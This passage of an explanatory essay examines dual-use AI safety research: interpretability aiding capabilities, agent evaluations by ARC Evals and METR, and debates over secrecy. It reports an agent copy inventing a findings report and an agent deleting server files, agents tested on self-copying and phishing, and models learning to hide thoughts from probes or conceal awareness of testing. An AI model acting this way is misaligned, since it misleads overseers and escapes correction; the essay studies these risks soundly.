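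The two existing state space designs they tried, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models struggled to remember what came after a particular event, and to compare symbols in different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It computes three signals from each word, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

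where ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, and each SSM is a small state space model. In the associative recall example, SSM_shift remembers that the previous symbol was "a". Multiplying its output by *V* lets the 2 through only because it came straight after "a", and SSM_diag then stores the 2. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* releases it.

The table gives accuracy on the two tasks, then the perplexity of larger models (about 125 million parameters) on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

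| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

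The new layer closed most of the gap with transformers, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers outperformed them. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. It also averaged 56.8% on a set of language tasks, compared with 54.6% for the transformer. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

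Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The older Gated State Spaces design also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers, and H3 improved on that hybrid by only 0.2. The speed came from how state space models work, which had nothing to do with induction heads. Associative recall was also an older task, from a 2016 paper. The interpretability research mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think these small tests would predict how well a model handles real language, and for the pure state space designs the tests did.

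Researchers then built another design, Hyena, on H3 and also credited interpretability research. In December 2023 Dao and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a simpler successor to H3, and again tested it on an induction-head task. AI21, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Pure state space models still have weaknesses. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a paper reporting that transformers are better at copying, an ability close to the one the tests were meant to measure. AI companies rarely disclose the designs of their strongest models, so it is unclear whether any of those models use Mamba layers.

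*Interpretability externalities case study*, written before Mamba, predicted that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much and that such designs were unlikely to become the state of the art. The case still made its author take the risks of publishing more seriously, because the worry had previously been mostly theoretical. The author saw a strong argument for keeping most good interpretability research unpublished, but also thought that alignment was unlikely to succeed without such research and that secrecy would slow it badly. The post reached no conclusion. Later hybrids suggest that it somewhat underestimated the designs, though they don't show that the induction-head paper made them arrive much sooner.

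One commenter on the case study was more pessimistic. The commenter thought interpretability had led to few lasting capability advances, as people often point out, but to just as few alignment methods, and that many more papers used it for capabilities. The commenter blamed research that explores models in general, and recommended studying something directly relevant to alignment, such as a model's values. Others replied that interpretability had contributed to several methods for steering or editing models, and that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Focusing is sensible where possible, but a researcher looking for unknown dangers can't say beforehand which part of the network matters.

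### Measuring the effect on capabilities

In another forum discussion, a commenter challenged people to name one substantial advance in the best models that interpretability had decisively influenced. The commenter said the field had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning that its research had almost no unintended effect on capabilities. Someone offered Hyena, but could say only that it might let models handle much longer texts if it lived up to its paper.

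The commenter wanted researchers to measure the effect instead of arguing about it. They would run general capability tests and a safety test, such as one for detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model, and see which scores a new method improved. An earlier series of forum posts had applied this idea to image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unusual images, so a team could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more accurate one. If the trend continued, however, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on this task. The posts recommended looking for methods that do better than the trend.

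In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did a related analysis of language models. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

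Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of whether a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so this alignment test was mostly measuring capability. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low, and found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would fall below that level. They gave plausible arguments for and against each area of research to show that such arguments settle little.

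These measurements are useful for checking a researcher's claim that her method helps only safety, but less useful for deciding whether to publish an idea. A correlation across existing models shows what a benchmark measures, but it doesn't predict what a particular paper will lead to. Testing a model before and after a change detects only the direct effects of the change. Olsson and colleagues' explanation of induction heads didn't change any model's scores, so this test would have found no externality, but Fu and colleagues used the explanation to design H3.

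### Steiner's technology tree

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, wrote about these indirect effects in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023). He imagined a game in which players unlock technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach. The aim is to reach an aligned superintelligence before anyone reaches an unaligned one. Other players want profit or knowledge, or are in a hurry. Research is good if unlocking it without any effort would improve the chance of winning, given what everyone else is likely to do with it. Whether a finding is good could therefore depend on the situation.

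Steiner distinguished two ways alignment research can help capabilities. Companies use some of it, such as RLHF, for its intended purpose. He found this partly reassuring, because a method good enough to make a dangerous AI usable should also be good for building a safe one, though he shared Habryka's worry about profits. Other research, such as making models cope with unusual inputs, is only one step in a plan for alignment, and people can take that step and ignore the rest. Most interpretability research seems to be of this kind, since understanding a model doesn't by itself make it safe. Steiner worried less about making existing products 5% better than about helping to create an entirely new ability.

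He also rejected the idea that one safety researcher can't matter among so many capabilities researchers. He put the ratio at about 1,000 to one, but a large 2022 machine learning conference had only about 50 papers on coping with unusual inputs, and most of them weren't aimed at very powerful AI. He guessed that a safety researcher's work competes with that of only about ten people. That figure is little more than intuition, but he is right that the total number of people in AI is a poor guide to how many work on a given problem.

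Steiner nevertheless saw little use for secrecy. He thought it was usually better not to do research that other people shouldn't know about. He made an exception for researchers who learn something surprising or change their minds partway through. He also expected secrecy to become more attractive to companies close to building superintelligence, but thought that until then secrets lost their value quickly.

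### Training models on their own internals

By 2026 researchers were using interpretability to improve models directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to stop a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 from making up facts. A stronger model with web search first labelled Gemma's claims as supported or made up. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity, and other probes to detect whether Gemma had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim. They then used the second set of probes to reward Gemma for good corrections.

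The resulting system was 58% less likely to make things up, and the model did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims initially. The rest required continuing to run the probes to detect errors and prompt the model to fix them. With the same monitoring, the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

By the test of separate scores, this is a safety improvement with no capabilities externality, but the method may have other uses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, works best in areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer cheaply. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes cost about a ninetieth as much per rewarded correction as the stronger model. A similar method might let companies train models on many other tasks that are expensive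 to check.

Goodfire hopes for much larger gains. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns arithmetic from answers written in pirate slang and picks up the slang as well. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each answer and keep only the arithmetic. It expects this to make training more efficient as well as safer. It also says it is not trying to build a superintelligence that improves itself.

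Critics objected mainly that such training could ruin a safety tool. If engineers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a bad thought, the model may learn to have the thought in a form the probe misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises this worry, though its author wasn't sure it applied to Goodfire's more selective method. The two researchers who wrote in 2023 about publishing had warned that companies might train against published tests for deception. Goodfire replied that its hallucination probe still worked on the trained model, and suggested using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing.

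Safety researchers use interpretability tools to check models. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If training taught models to hide such beliefs, the loss to safety could outweigh any gain in capability.

Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He thought that nobody knew how easily training would break the tools, and that safety researchers should find out. He guessed that using a model's internals purely to improve its capabilities, such as by making it write tidier code, would damage the tools less than using the internals to make it safe. He also doubted that leading companies would adopt the technique soon, because it would be hard to fit into their training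 systems, though one person replied that they could do it in a few days at most.

Another commenter expected companies to use any method that made their models more useful unless somebody had already shown that it taught the models to hide bad behaviour. Nanda answered that outsiders could easily test for this, but that companies might need more than evidence of hiding before they gave up a useful method. A researcher who publishes such a method could at least run the test first and include the result.

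## The case for openness, as argued over language-model agents in 2023

Testing an AI model can also produce ideas for making models more capable. To find out whether a language model could do something dangerous, testers have to help it try, and whatever helps it in a test may also help it in a product. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became a separate organisation called METR, faced this problem in 2023. The team built agents out of language models to see whether they could acquire money and copy themselves to new servers, and then had to decide how much to tell the public about them. Paul Christiano, who ran the centre, thought the team should eventually share considerably more than it did.

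### How scaffolding turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding turns it into an agent by running it in a loop.

1. The scaffolding program sends the model a goal and a list of commands it can use, such as running a line of code or opening a web page.
2. The model writes out some reasoning, followed by a command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to a record of what has happened so far.
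4. The program sends the record back to the model, which chooses the next command.

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many of these programs save older material in files and bring back the parts that resemble the current problem. Some also let the model give a subtask to a new copy of itself, which reports back when it finishes.

An early ARC Evals test showed how this can go wrong. The team asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to add a feature to its own scaffolding. The model sensibly delegated finding the relevant lines of code to a copy of itself. The copy found nothing but wrote a summary of findings anyway, so the first model had to work from an invented report. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server.

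Developers can often improve an agent by noticing a mistake and adding a sentence to the prompt. ARC Evals gave an example in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). After GPT-4 tried to use a file-summarising command on a web address, the team added a line to the prompt saying that the command didn't work on web addresses. A detailed description of an agent's mistakes therefore shows developers what to fix.

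### The argument over AutoGPT

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. A similar program called BabyAGI came out three days later. By mid-April, Kahn (2023) was writing about the excitement in Fortune, under the headline *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Somebody had already given a copy of AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT.

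ChaosGPT made no progress, and AutoGPT itself was not much use because it got distracted and often got stuck repeating the same step. But its developers had put very little work into it, so improvements seemed likely to be easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On AutoGPT* that once an agent can reliably complete a subtask, it can combine several of them into a larger one, and that people still had plenty to try.

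Alignment researchers with ideas for improving language-model agents, or for new ways to use them, now had to decide whether to share those ideas. A LessWrong user raised the question in *Should we openly talk about explicit use cases for AutoGPT*. The user thought many people had considered such agents before anyone released one, and that their caution might have delayed the agents by a month or two. One person replied that it was conceited to think a forum discussion could make a predictable difference when so many other people were publishing about GPT. Another thought that discussing a particular project where capable people would read about it made somebody more likely to build it. Someone else would probably have the same idea eventually, but not immediately.

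One participant would never publicly suggest a way to improve AutoGPT, but thought discussing its possible uses was fairly harmless, and perhaps useful, because it would alert people to future dangers. The same person thought the scaffolding hardly mattered compared with the model, since a few people had written AutoGPT as a side project, while training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The participant added that it might even be better to have the scaffolding early, so that testers could try it on each new model before the public did. Someone replied that more effort might still produce better agents, even though the first version had been easy to write. For example, developers could train a model specifically to work as an agent.

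Some people hoped that agents would frighten the public. In *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a commenter expected that agents like AutoGPT might cause a disaster alarming enough for countries to ban training larger models, without killing everyone. The commenter didn't want this to happen, but thought it would be better than a first disaster that did kill everyone.

### Why Seth Herd stopped keeping quiet

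Seth Herd had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking. He believed a language model could become much more capable if developers added abilities it lacked, such as long-term memory and checking its own progress. He had kept fairly quiet about this because he considered it an infohazard, and he suspected many others had done the same.

Seth Herd changed his mind because of AutoGPT. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, which he wrote quickly in April 2023, he called agents terrible news for capabilities but thought they might make parts of alignment much easier. Agents are given goals and reason about them in English, so anyone can read what they are planning. He wrote that he first felt a visceral fear of AI when he read ChaosGPT's plans.

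In a longer post on 18 April, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd explained why he no longer saw much point in staying silent. Other people were already building agents, and well-known neuroscience papers covered the principles he had been keeping to himself. He had also found that not discussing agents had kept him from thinking through what they would mean for alignment. MIRI's researchers had also found that fear of infohazards inhibited their thinking, but they responded by discussing ideas privately instead of publishing them as Herd did.

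His post contained capability ideas as well as arguments about alignment. For example, he suggested that the scaffolding could prompt the model to check whether the recent past seemed repetitive, to stop the agent from getting stuck in a loop. Many developers would have thought of this small idea, but it shows how hard it is to discuss the safety of agents in detail without discussing how to improve them.

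Herd was less sure whether safety researchers should go further and help build better agents. Commenting on *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns* that summer, he said safety researchers could contribute to one kind of capabilities research if they really thought it was safer, but that it was not yet clear whether agents were safer.

### What ARC Evals left out

In early 2023, ARC Evals' initial default was not to publish any capabilities or methods it discovered. It worried that a startup might see an agent scam somebody in a test and turn the same ability into a product, or that developers would try to raise their models' scores even on a test of dangerous behaviour.

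The team had already had some influence on AutoGPT. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks released in March 2023, briefly described ARC Evals' tests, and Richards later told the team that this description had inspired him. ARC Evals reported this in *Managing risks of our own work*, but thought that somebody would soon have built something like AutoGPT anyway, because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, had worked independently and started earlier. Still, this is a fairly clear case of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, since Richards needed only to hear what the team had tried.

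In August 2023 ARC Evals published its first full report, on four agents it had built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It tested them on 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. The agents were far from able to survive and spread without human help. One tried to copy Harvard's login page from its own written summary of the page, and the copy was unconvincing.

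The team left out the agents' complete transcripts, the scaffolding code and a more detailed account of what the agents did well and badly. Other researchers who evaluate AI safety could ask to see more, and the team planned to share some of the material with policymakers and AI companies. The companies were best placed to use it to build stronger agents, but they also had the models that the tests were meant to make safer.

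ARC Evals made these omissions even though its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. Some people who read a draft had significant concerns, so the team decided to err on the side of caution until there had been more public discussion. This gave the most worried reviewers something close to a veto, which is what Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity would tend to produce.

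The omissions don't seem to have much hindered anyone who wanted a comparable agent. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an outsider writing one alone and getting similar results. In the comments, its author estimated having spent two or three hours improving the prompt, and had skipped the last three tasks because the agent seemed very unlikely to succeed at them. Another reader thought the report made agents look weaker than they were. This reader had signed up for a commercial browsing agent and, in about 20 minutes, got it to do something close to one of the report's tasks: find the email addresses of two people who had recently joined a particular company. Without the transcripts and code, outsiders could not easily tell whether the models or the scaffolding had caused ARC Evals' agents to fail.

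### Christiano's case for agents made of readable steps

Christiano wrote his argument in July 2023 at the request of the ARC Evals team, but spoke only for himself. He wanted people to share the tasks they use to test agents, the results, and their observations about what agents do well and badly. He thought they should also share small improvements in how to build an agent if these were hard to separate from the rest. He knew many people in the effective altruism movement disagreed.

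He thought language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Most fears of an AI takeover concern models that developers train as a whole to achieve some measurable result, without understanding how the models do it. Such a model may learn to get a high score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking, or to behave well only while people are watching. An agent like AutoGPT instead takes one step at a time, and a person who understood the goal would probably approve of each step. People can read the steps and intervene.

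Better scaffolding also lets a weaker model do the same job. Christiano expected smaller models to be less capable of deceiving people, so he thought that, for any given level of ability, the world would be safer if more of that ability came from scaffolding and less from the model itself. One commenter agreed but saw no need to help, because companies were going to build agents anyway. Christiano mostly agreed, and he strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way of making AI safer, since capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He was arguing instead that safety researchers should worry less about speeding agents up by accident.

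Another commenter doubted that the safety advantage would last. Once agents could compete with people at many kinds of work, companies would have a strong incentive to improve them by any available method, even training that made their reasoning unreadable.

### The overhang and the value of a later day

Christiano's next argument applies even if agents are no safer than other kinds of AI. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, many easy improvements would remain, and somebody could make them all at once later, when the models were more dangerous. These unused improvements are called an overhang. Making some of them early speeds up AI progress now but leaves fewer for later. Christiano thought the same was true of hardware. If AI companies bought every available chip this year, they could train larger models next year,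 but after that they would have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day, later progress would slow by half a day, so powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner. But he also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because far more people would be working on the risks and they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought the later time would also be more valuable for policy, since governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

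If *r* is the part of a day that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net gain from losing one day now, measured in present days, is

*r* × *v* − 1.

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and said that a later day might be worth much more than two present days. The table shows how much the result depends on these guesses.

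| Part of the day that comes back | Later day worth 1 day now | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth twice as much as a present one and every value of *r* in his range is equally likely, the average result is a loss of a tenth of a day. That is close enough to zero to fit his conclusion. He felt ambivalent about speeding up agents but tentatively guessed it was good.

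The first column of results applies if Soares is right about serial time, because research that can't be divided among people loses as much from a day lost now as from a day lost later. In that column, the trade is bad for every value of *r* in Christiano's range. Christiano expected technical work on risk to increase enormously as AI became dangerous, which would help a great deal with research that can be divided up but much less with serial research.

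Commenters also questioned *r*. One thought that people who worked on agents now would get better at building them and so make faster use of each new model, in which case *r* might be very small or even negative. Christiano had heard this argument about momentum before, but thought the last ten years of AI progress was evidence against it. Another reader noted that the calculation assumes there will be a later period in which to recover the lost time, which there won't be if the next big improvement is itself the dangerous one.

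Nobody has measured *r*, and it is hard to see how anyone could without knowing how fast AI would have progressed if people had kept quiet. The overhang is a good reason to doubt that one day of faster progress now always means one day less in total, but it does not by itself show that speeding up agents does good.

### What people gain from knowing what AI can do

Christiano put more weight on the value of understanding AI's abilities, and later said that he should perhaps have started with it. A company that underestimates its model won't protect it well enough from theft. Even a cautious company might wrongly believe that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust a meaningless test result. Governments are unlikely to act until they can see that AI systems are dangerous, and Christiano wanted tests to show them this before a catastrophe did.

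Christiano thought that realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. He agreed that sharing the information needed for this would also speed up AI, by attracting investors and showing researchers what to fix. But he estimated that the benefits of sharing it were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm, though he called this a wild guess. On that estimate, if better understanding cut the risk by 20%, the faster progress would add back only 2% to 4%.

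His reasons for expecting little harm are more useful than the number. The people who most want to build powerful AI are already working about as fast as their chips, money and staff allow, so wider enthusiasm doesn't speed them up in proportion. They also know from daily experience what their models can do, so a published test mostly informs people outside the field, such as officials and academics. He added that scaling up models had driven recent progress much more than any detailed knowledge of their weaknesses, and that several people had independently discovered chain of thought soon after GPT-3 appeared.

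This argument is strongest for test results and weakest for the details of an agent's design. An official who wants to know whether an AI system can run a phishing campaign needs the result and some assurance that the testers tried hard. She doesn't need the scaffolding code, which would mostly help other developers and testers. Christiano's proposal covered design details only when they were hard to separate from the evaluation, but they often are, as the example of GPT-4 and the web address shows.

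One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that better agents were good for safety, but thought understanding AI was valuable enough to justify sharing most test results. The commenter worried that AI companies would compete for the highest score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. A member of the team replied that the report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

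### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka also thought that sharing information about AI's capabilities was probably good. But he disagreed that progress on agents was good for safety, because he expected a different kind of agent from the one Christiano described.

Christiano imagined models solving small, understandable tasks, which people or scaffolding would combine into larger ones. Habryka said that AutoGPT, the obvious example, did not work. He had looked for tasks where dividing the work among copies of a model did better than writing a good prompt, and had found none that weren't contrived. He expected companies to put models into complicated environments, such as games, and train them end to end with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the final outcome and letting them find their own way there. He thought this was among the worst ways to build AI that people could understand and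 control. As models became more capable, he expected them to do more of their reasoning internally, making the chain of thought a less faithful account of it.

Someone offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well, as a counterexample. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time and found that those parts mattered. Habryka agreed it was a good example, but suspected that a company with full access to the model would instead train it to play the game and use much simpler scaffolding.

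Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in writing, and that they seemed to do this by copying how people think. He was willing to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would grow, and that tool use would widen it further. He gave a 50% chance that dividing up tasks would help about as much as written reasoning did. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference. He agreed that for questions of a given difficulty, written reasoning might become less faithful as models grew strong enough to answer without it, but he expected models to keep using understandable steps for harder questions.

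### What happened to the two forecasts

Habryka was right about training. From late 2024, OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies released reasoning models, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. These models were far better at mathematics and programming. Herd reached a similar conclusion when he reviewed *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* around the end of 2024. Chain of thought had worked less well by default than he expected, and it took special training to make it work. He suggested that people don't write down enough of their step-by-step thinking for models to learn it from ordinary text.

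Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter more. The new models got much of their advantage from writing long chains of thought, and for a while this made them easier to monitor than many people had feared. Scaffolding is still relevant too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which studies scaffolding that improves automatically, proposes that the benefit should be clearest on unfamiliar tasks that are still very hard for current agents.

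It is less clear who was right about whether people would be able to read a model's reasoning. In a later comment under Christiano's post, someone told Habryka that his prediction had largely failed, citing research in which models were bad at combining even two or three facts without writing anything down. Habryka replied that models could already solve most problems without visible reasoning and needed it only for the hardest ones. He added that strange things were appearing in the DeepSeek model's chains of thought.

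Evidence since then has shifted in Habryka's favour. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. But the institute found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, so Christiano had reason to value it.

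Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. This fits Christiano's view that it is safer to get a given level of ability from a weaker model with better scaffolding. But companies both built better agents and trained stronger models to run them.

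These points weaken the claim that safety researchers can relax about speeding up agents because their reasoning is easy to follow. They weaken the case for publishing test results much less. If models' reasoning is becoming harder to follow, the public has a greater need for tests that show what the models can do. The institute's report is the kind of information Christiano wanted people to share.

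The overhang is harder to check. Herd noted in his review that companies had been more enthusiastic about better models, and less about better agents, than he had expected in 2023. They were only turning to agents when he wrote the review. The publicity around AutoGPT apparently didn't lead them to use up the easy improvements quickly, so any overhang probably lasted at least another year.

### Cotra's survey

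Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him about sharing information on capabilities, and said he would become more doubtful if they didn't. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy soon asked a closely related question. She wanted to fund researchers to measure what language-model agents could do in the real world, which she expected to shorten timelines, though she thought the benefits would be larger. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, in September 2023 she asked 47 experienced people who worked full-time on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe whether the funding would do more good than harm.

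Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, 1 leaned negative and 4 had no idea. Nobody gave the most negative answer. Their first instincts were more mixed. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on what the money paid for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading model to act in many game environments, and probably fine to fund training runs that cost less than $1 million.

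Soares thought that seeing what AI systems could do was probably necessary, but worried that tests would miss the real dangers and make people feel safe. He also saw no workable plan for what to do when a test showed that a model was dangerous, and would have preferred people to start putting hard limits on capabilities immediately.

A commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she chose whom to ask, and the answers were not anonymous. Her email began by saying she wanted to launch the programme. Anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to tell her the programme was harmful. Cotra is also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and for that reason ARC Evals could not apply for the money.

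These are serious flaws, but the 17 people who didn't answer could not have reversed the result. Even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. Pressure to please a funder could have had a larger effect, but it probably doesn't explain why so few people leaned negative. Cotra had tried to represent every major school of thought and deliberately included groups that were sceptical of her view, such as MIRI, and 25 of the 30 respondents said they mostly relied on their own judgement. The survey is reasonable evidence that experienced safety researchers in 2023 supported measuring capabilities. It didn't ask about publishing scaffolding or transcripts, the question that had divided ARC Evals' reviewers.

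### What METR publishes now

ARC Evals had said it might release the missing material later, and it released much of it within months. In December 2023, a fuller version of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* included the prompts, links to full transcripts and a longer account of the agents' limitations. The team still withheld its scaffolding code. Under its new name, METR, it then began asking the public for help. In a post listed under the name of its founder, Beth Barnes, it offered the greater of $60 an hour or $200 an example for difficult debugging tasks to set for AI models.

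METR has since released example tasks and the code of some of its agents. It is now best known for estimating the length of task that each leading model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR publishes these estimates with the models' names, so companies can compare their results, as the commenter on Christiano's post had worried they would. It still keeps many of its tasks private, partly because a model that had seen them in training would appear more capable than it was.

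## The case against secrecy norms

ARC Evals withheld its scaffolding code even though its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk. Some people in AI safety think such caution has become a habit that damages safety research more than it slows AI. Most of them accept that a few ideas should stay secret, but they object to the effects of routinely treating ideas as too dangerous to discuss.

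### How claims of danger multiply

Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, argued against secrecy norms in August 2023. He had accepted the argument for secrecy when he entered the field, but changed his mind after seeing how secrecy worked in practice. He still thought that someone who discovered how to train models 100 times faster should generally not share the method. He listed four conditions that an idea should meet before anyone calls it an infohazard.

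Millidge's main argument is that secrecy norms give researchers an incentive to claim they have dangerous ideas. A researcher who says her idea is too dangerous to share implies that she was clever enough to think of it and responsible enough to keep quiet. Nobody can tell her that it won't work, or that someone published it years ago, because she won't say what it is. Millidge compared this to a share whose price climbs too high because investors can't bet against it. Since people gain respect from such claims and lose nothing when they are wrong, he expected the claims to multiply even if everyone was sincere.

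A researcher who decides not to pursue an idea may also mislead herself. She has little reason to search the literature for it, and she probably won't test it, because experiments take time and her colleagues may disapprove of capabilities work. She then keeps believing that she easily came up with something powerful, and concludes that dangerous ideas must be common. Millidge said he had often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, and later learned that it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. He thought many apparent gaps in the literature were places where doctoral students had tried something, failed, and been unable to publish the failure.

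Millidge didn't say what any of these ideas were, so readers can't check his account. When LessWrong users discussed the essay that December, one asked for examples. Someone offered a rumour from outside Conjecture that its staff had thought of chain of thought and decided to keep it secret, shortly before other people published it. If this is true, the staff were right that the idea was powerful, so it isn't an example of what Millidge described. An organisation could test his claim by keeping a dated list of the ideas it withholds and checking two years later how many have already been published or have failed when someone tried them.

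### Secrets as a source of rank and power

Millidge also thought that secrecy changes how people in an organisation treat one another. Access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, because senior staff know more of them and decide which ideas count as dangerous, and because joining a secret project shows that a person is trusted. People who can't discuss their work with colleagues lose the help that comes from explaining a problem aloud, and colleagues who are refused an explanation may reasonably feel distrusted. He had even seen people avoid passing on published papers, which left safety researchers knowing less about the latest AI capabilities.

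A leader can also say that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to explain, and staff can't argue with reasons they haven't heard. Millidge assumed for most of the essay that everyone meant well, but he warned that a dishonest leader could use secrecy rules to stop employees from telling each other about bad treatment, or to threaten a whistleblower.

Conjecture's written policy included safeguards against some of this. It didn't cover information that was merely embarrassing, and everyone who knew a secret could see how Leahy handled a suspected leak. Millidge didn't name an organisation, so it is unclear whether he thought such safeguards worked.

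### Whether progress depends on a few ideas

Millidge thought people in AI safety were too ready to imagine a lone genius solving alignment. He expected alignment to take many people building on one another's work over a long time, along with a lot of software for testing and monitoring AI systems. If so, sharing ideas only within a small trusted group would be a poor substitute for publishing them. The group would have more ideas than it could assess, and most of the important insights would come from people outside it. Millidge doubted that Einstein could have made his first great discoveries as a patent clerk if all the theoretical physics of the time had circulated privately among a few elite professors.

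Thane Ruthenis replied in the December discussion that the important question is whether a few ideas dominate, regardless of who has them. His examples included quantum mechanics, general relativity, and the use of gradient descent to train very deep networks. Each can be stated briefly, and most later work is applying it, which takes skill but can be divided among many people. If a small group finds an idea like this about AI and it leaks, thousands of engineers could make AI much more capable through fairly routine work.

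The user who posted Millidge's essay for discussion answered that routine work often matters more than the idea. This user argued that deep learning had advanced mainly through more computing power and data while the theory still hadn't caught up, just as steelmaking worked well long before anyone could explain it. But the user conceded that Ruthenis might be right that dangerous ideas of this kind exist, and wanted people to use the label less often and more carefully.

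Other commenters argued about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One thought nobody else was close to his discovery that every message contains a measurable number of bits, and that any channel with enough capacity can carry them with almost no errors. The commenter contrasted this with the transistor, whose inventors, also at Bell Labs, worried that another laboratory would build one first.

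A sceptic thought engineers would soon have managed without Shannon. The discussion turned to a code devised by Shannon's office mate, Richard Hamming, which protects four bits of data against a single error by sending seven bits. A cruder method is to send the four bits twice and add a check bit to each copy, which takes ten. Hamming's code therefore saves 30%. The sceptic considered this negligible when the cost of a transistor was halving every two or three years, which made hardware 30% cheaper in 12 to 18 months. The first commenter replied that people had sent messages over noisy telegraph lines for most of a century without finding any efficient code.

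Shannon is probably a good example of one person's idea mattering a great deal, but that doesn't justify the habit Millidge criticised. If a handful of ideas drive a field, very few of the ideas people withhold are among them. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is dangerous and researchers withhold one in 20. Then at most 2% of the withheld ideas are dangerous. Withholding the rest could still be worthwhile if leaking a dangerous one would be bad enough, but alignment research loses the harmless ideas too.

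### Whether slowing AI became the goal

Millidge was mainly concerned with secrets. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, posted on LessWrong in October 2023, made the broader complaint that alignment researchers had come to care more about timelines than about risk, and that many of them now treated slower progress as an end in itself.

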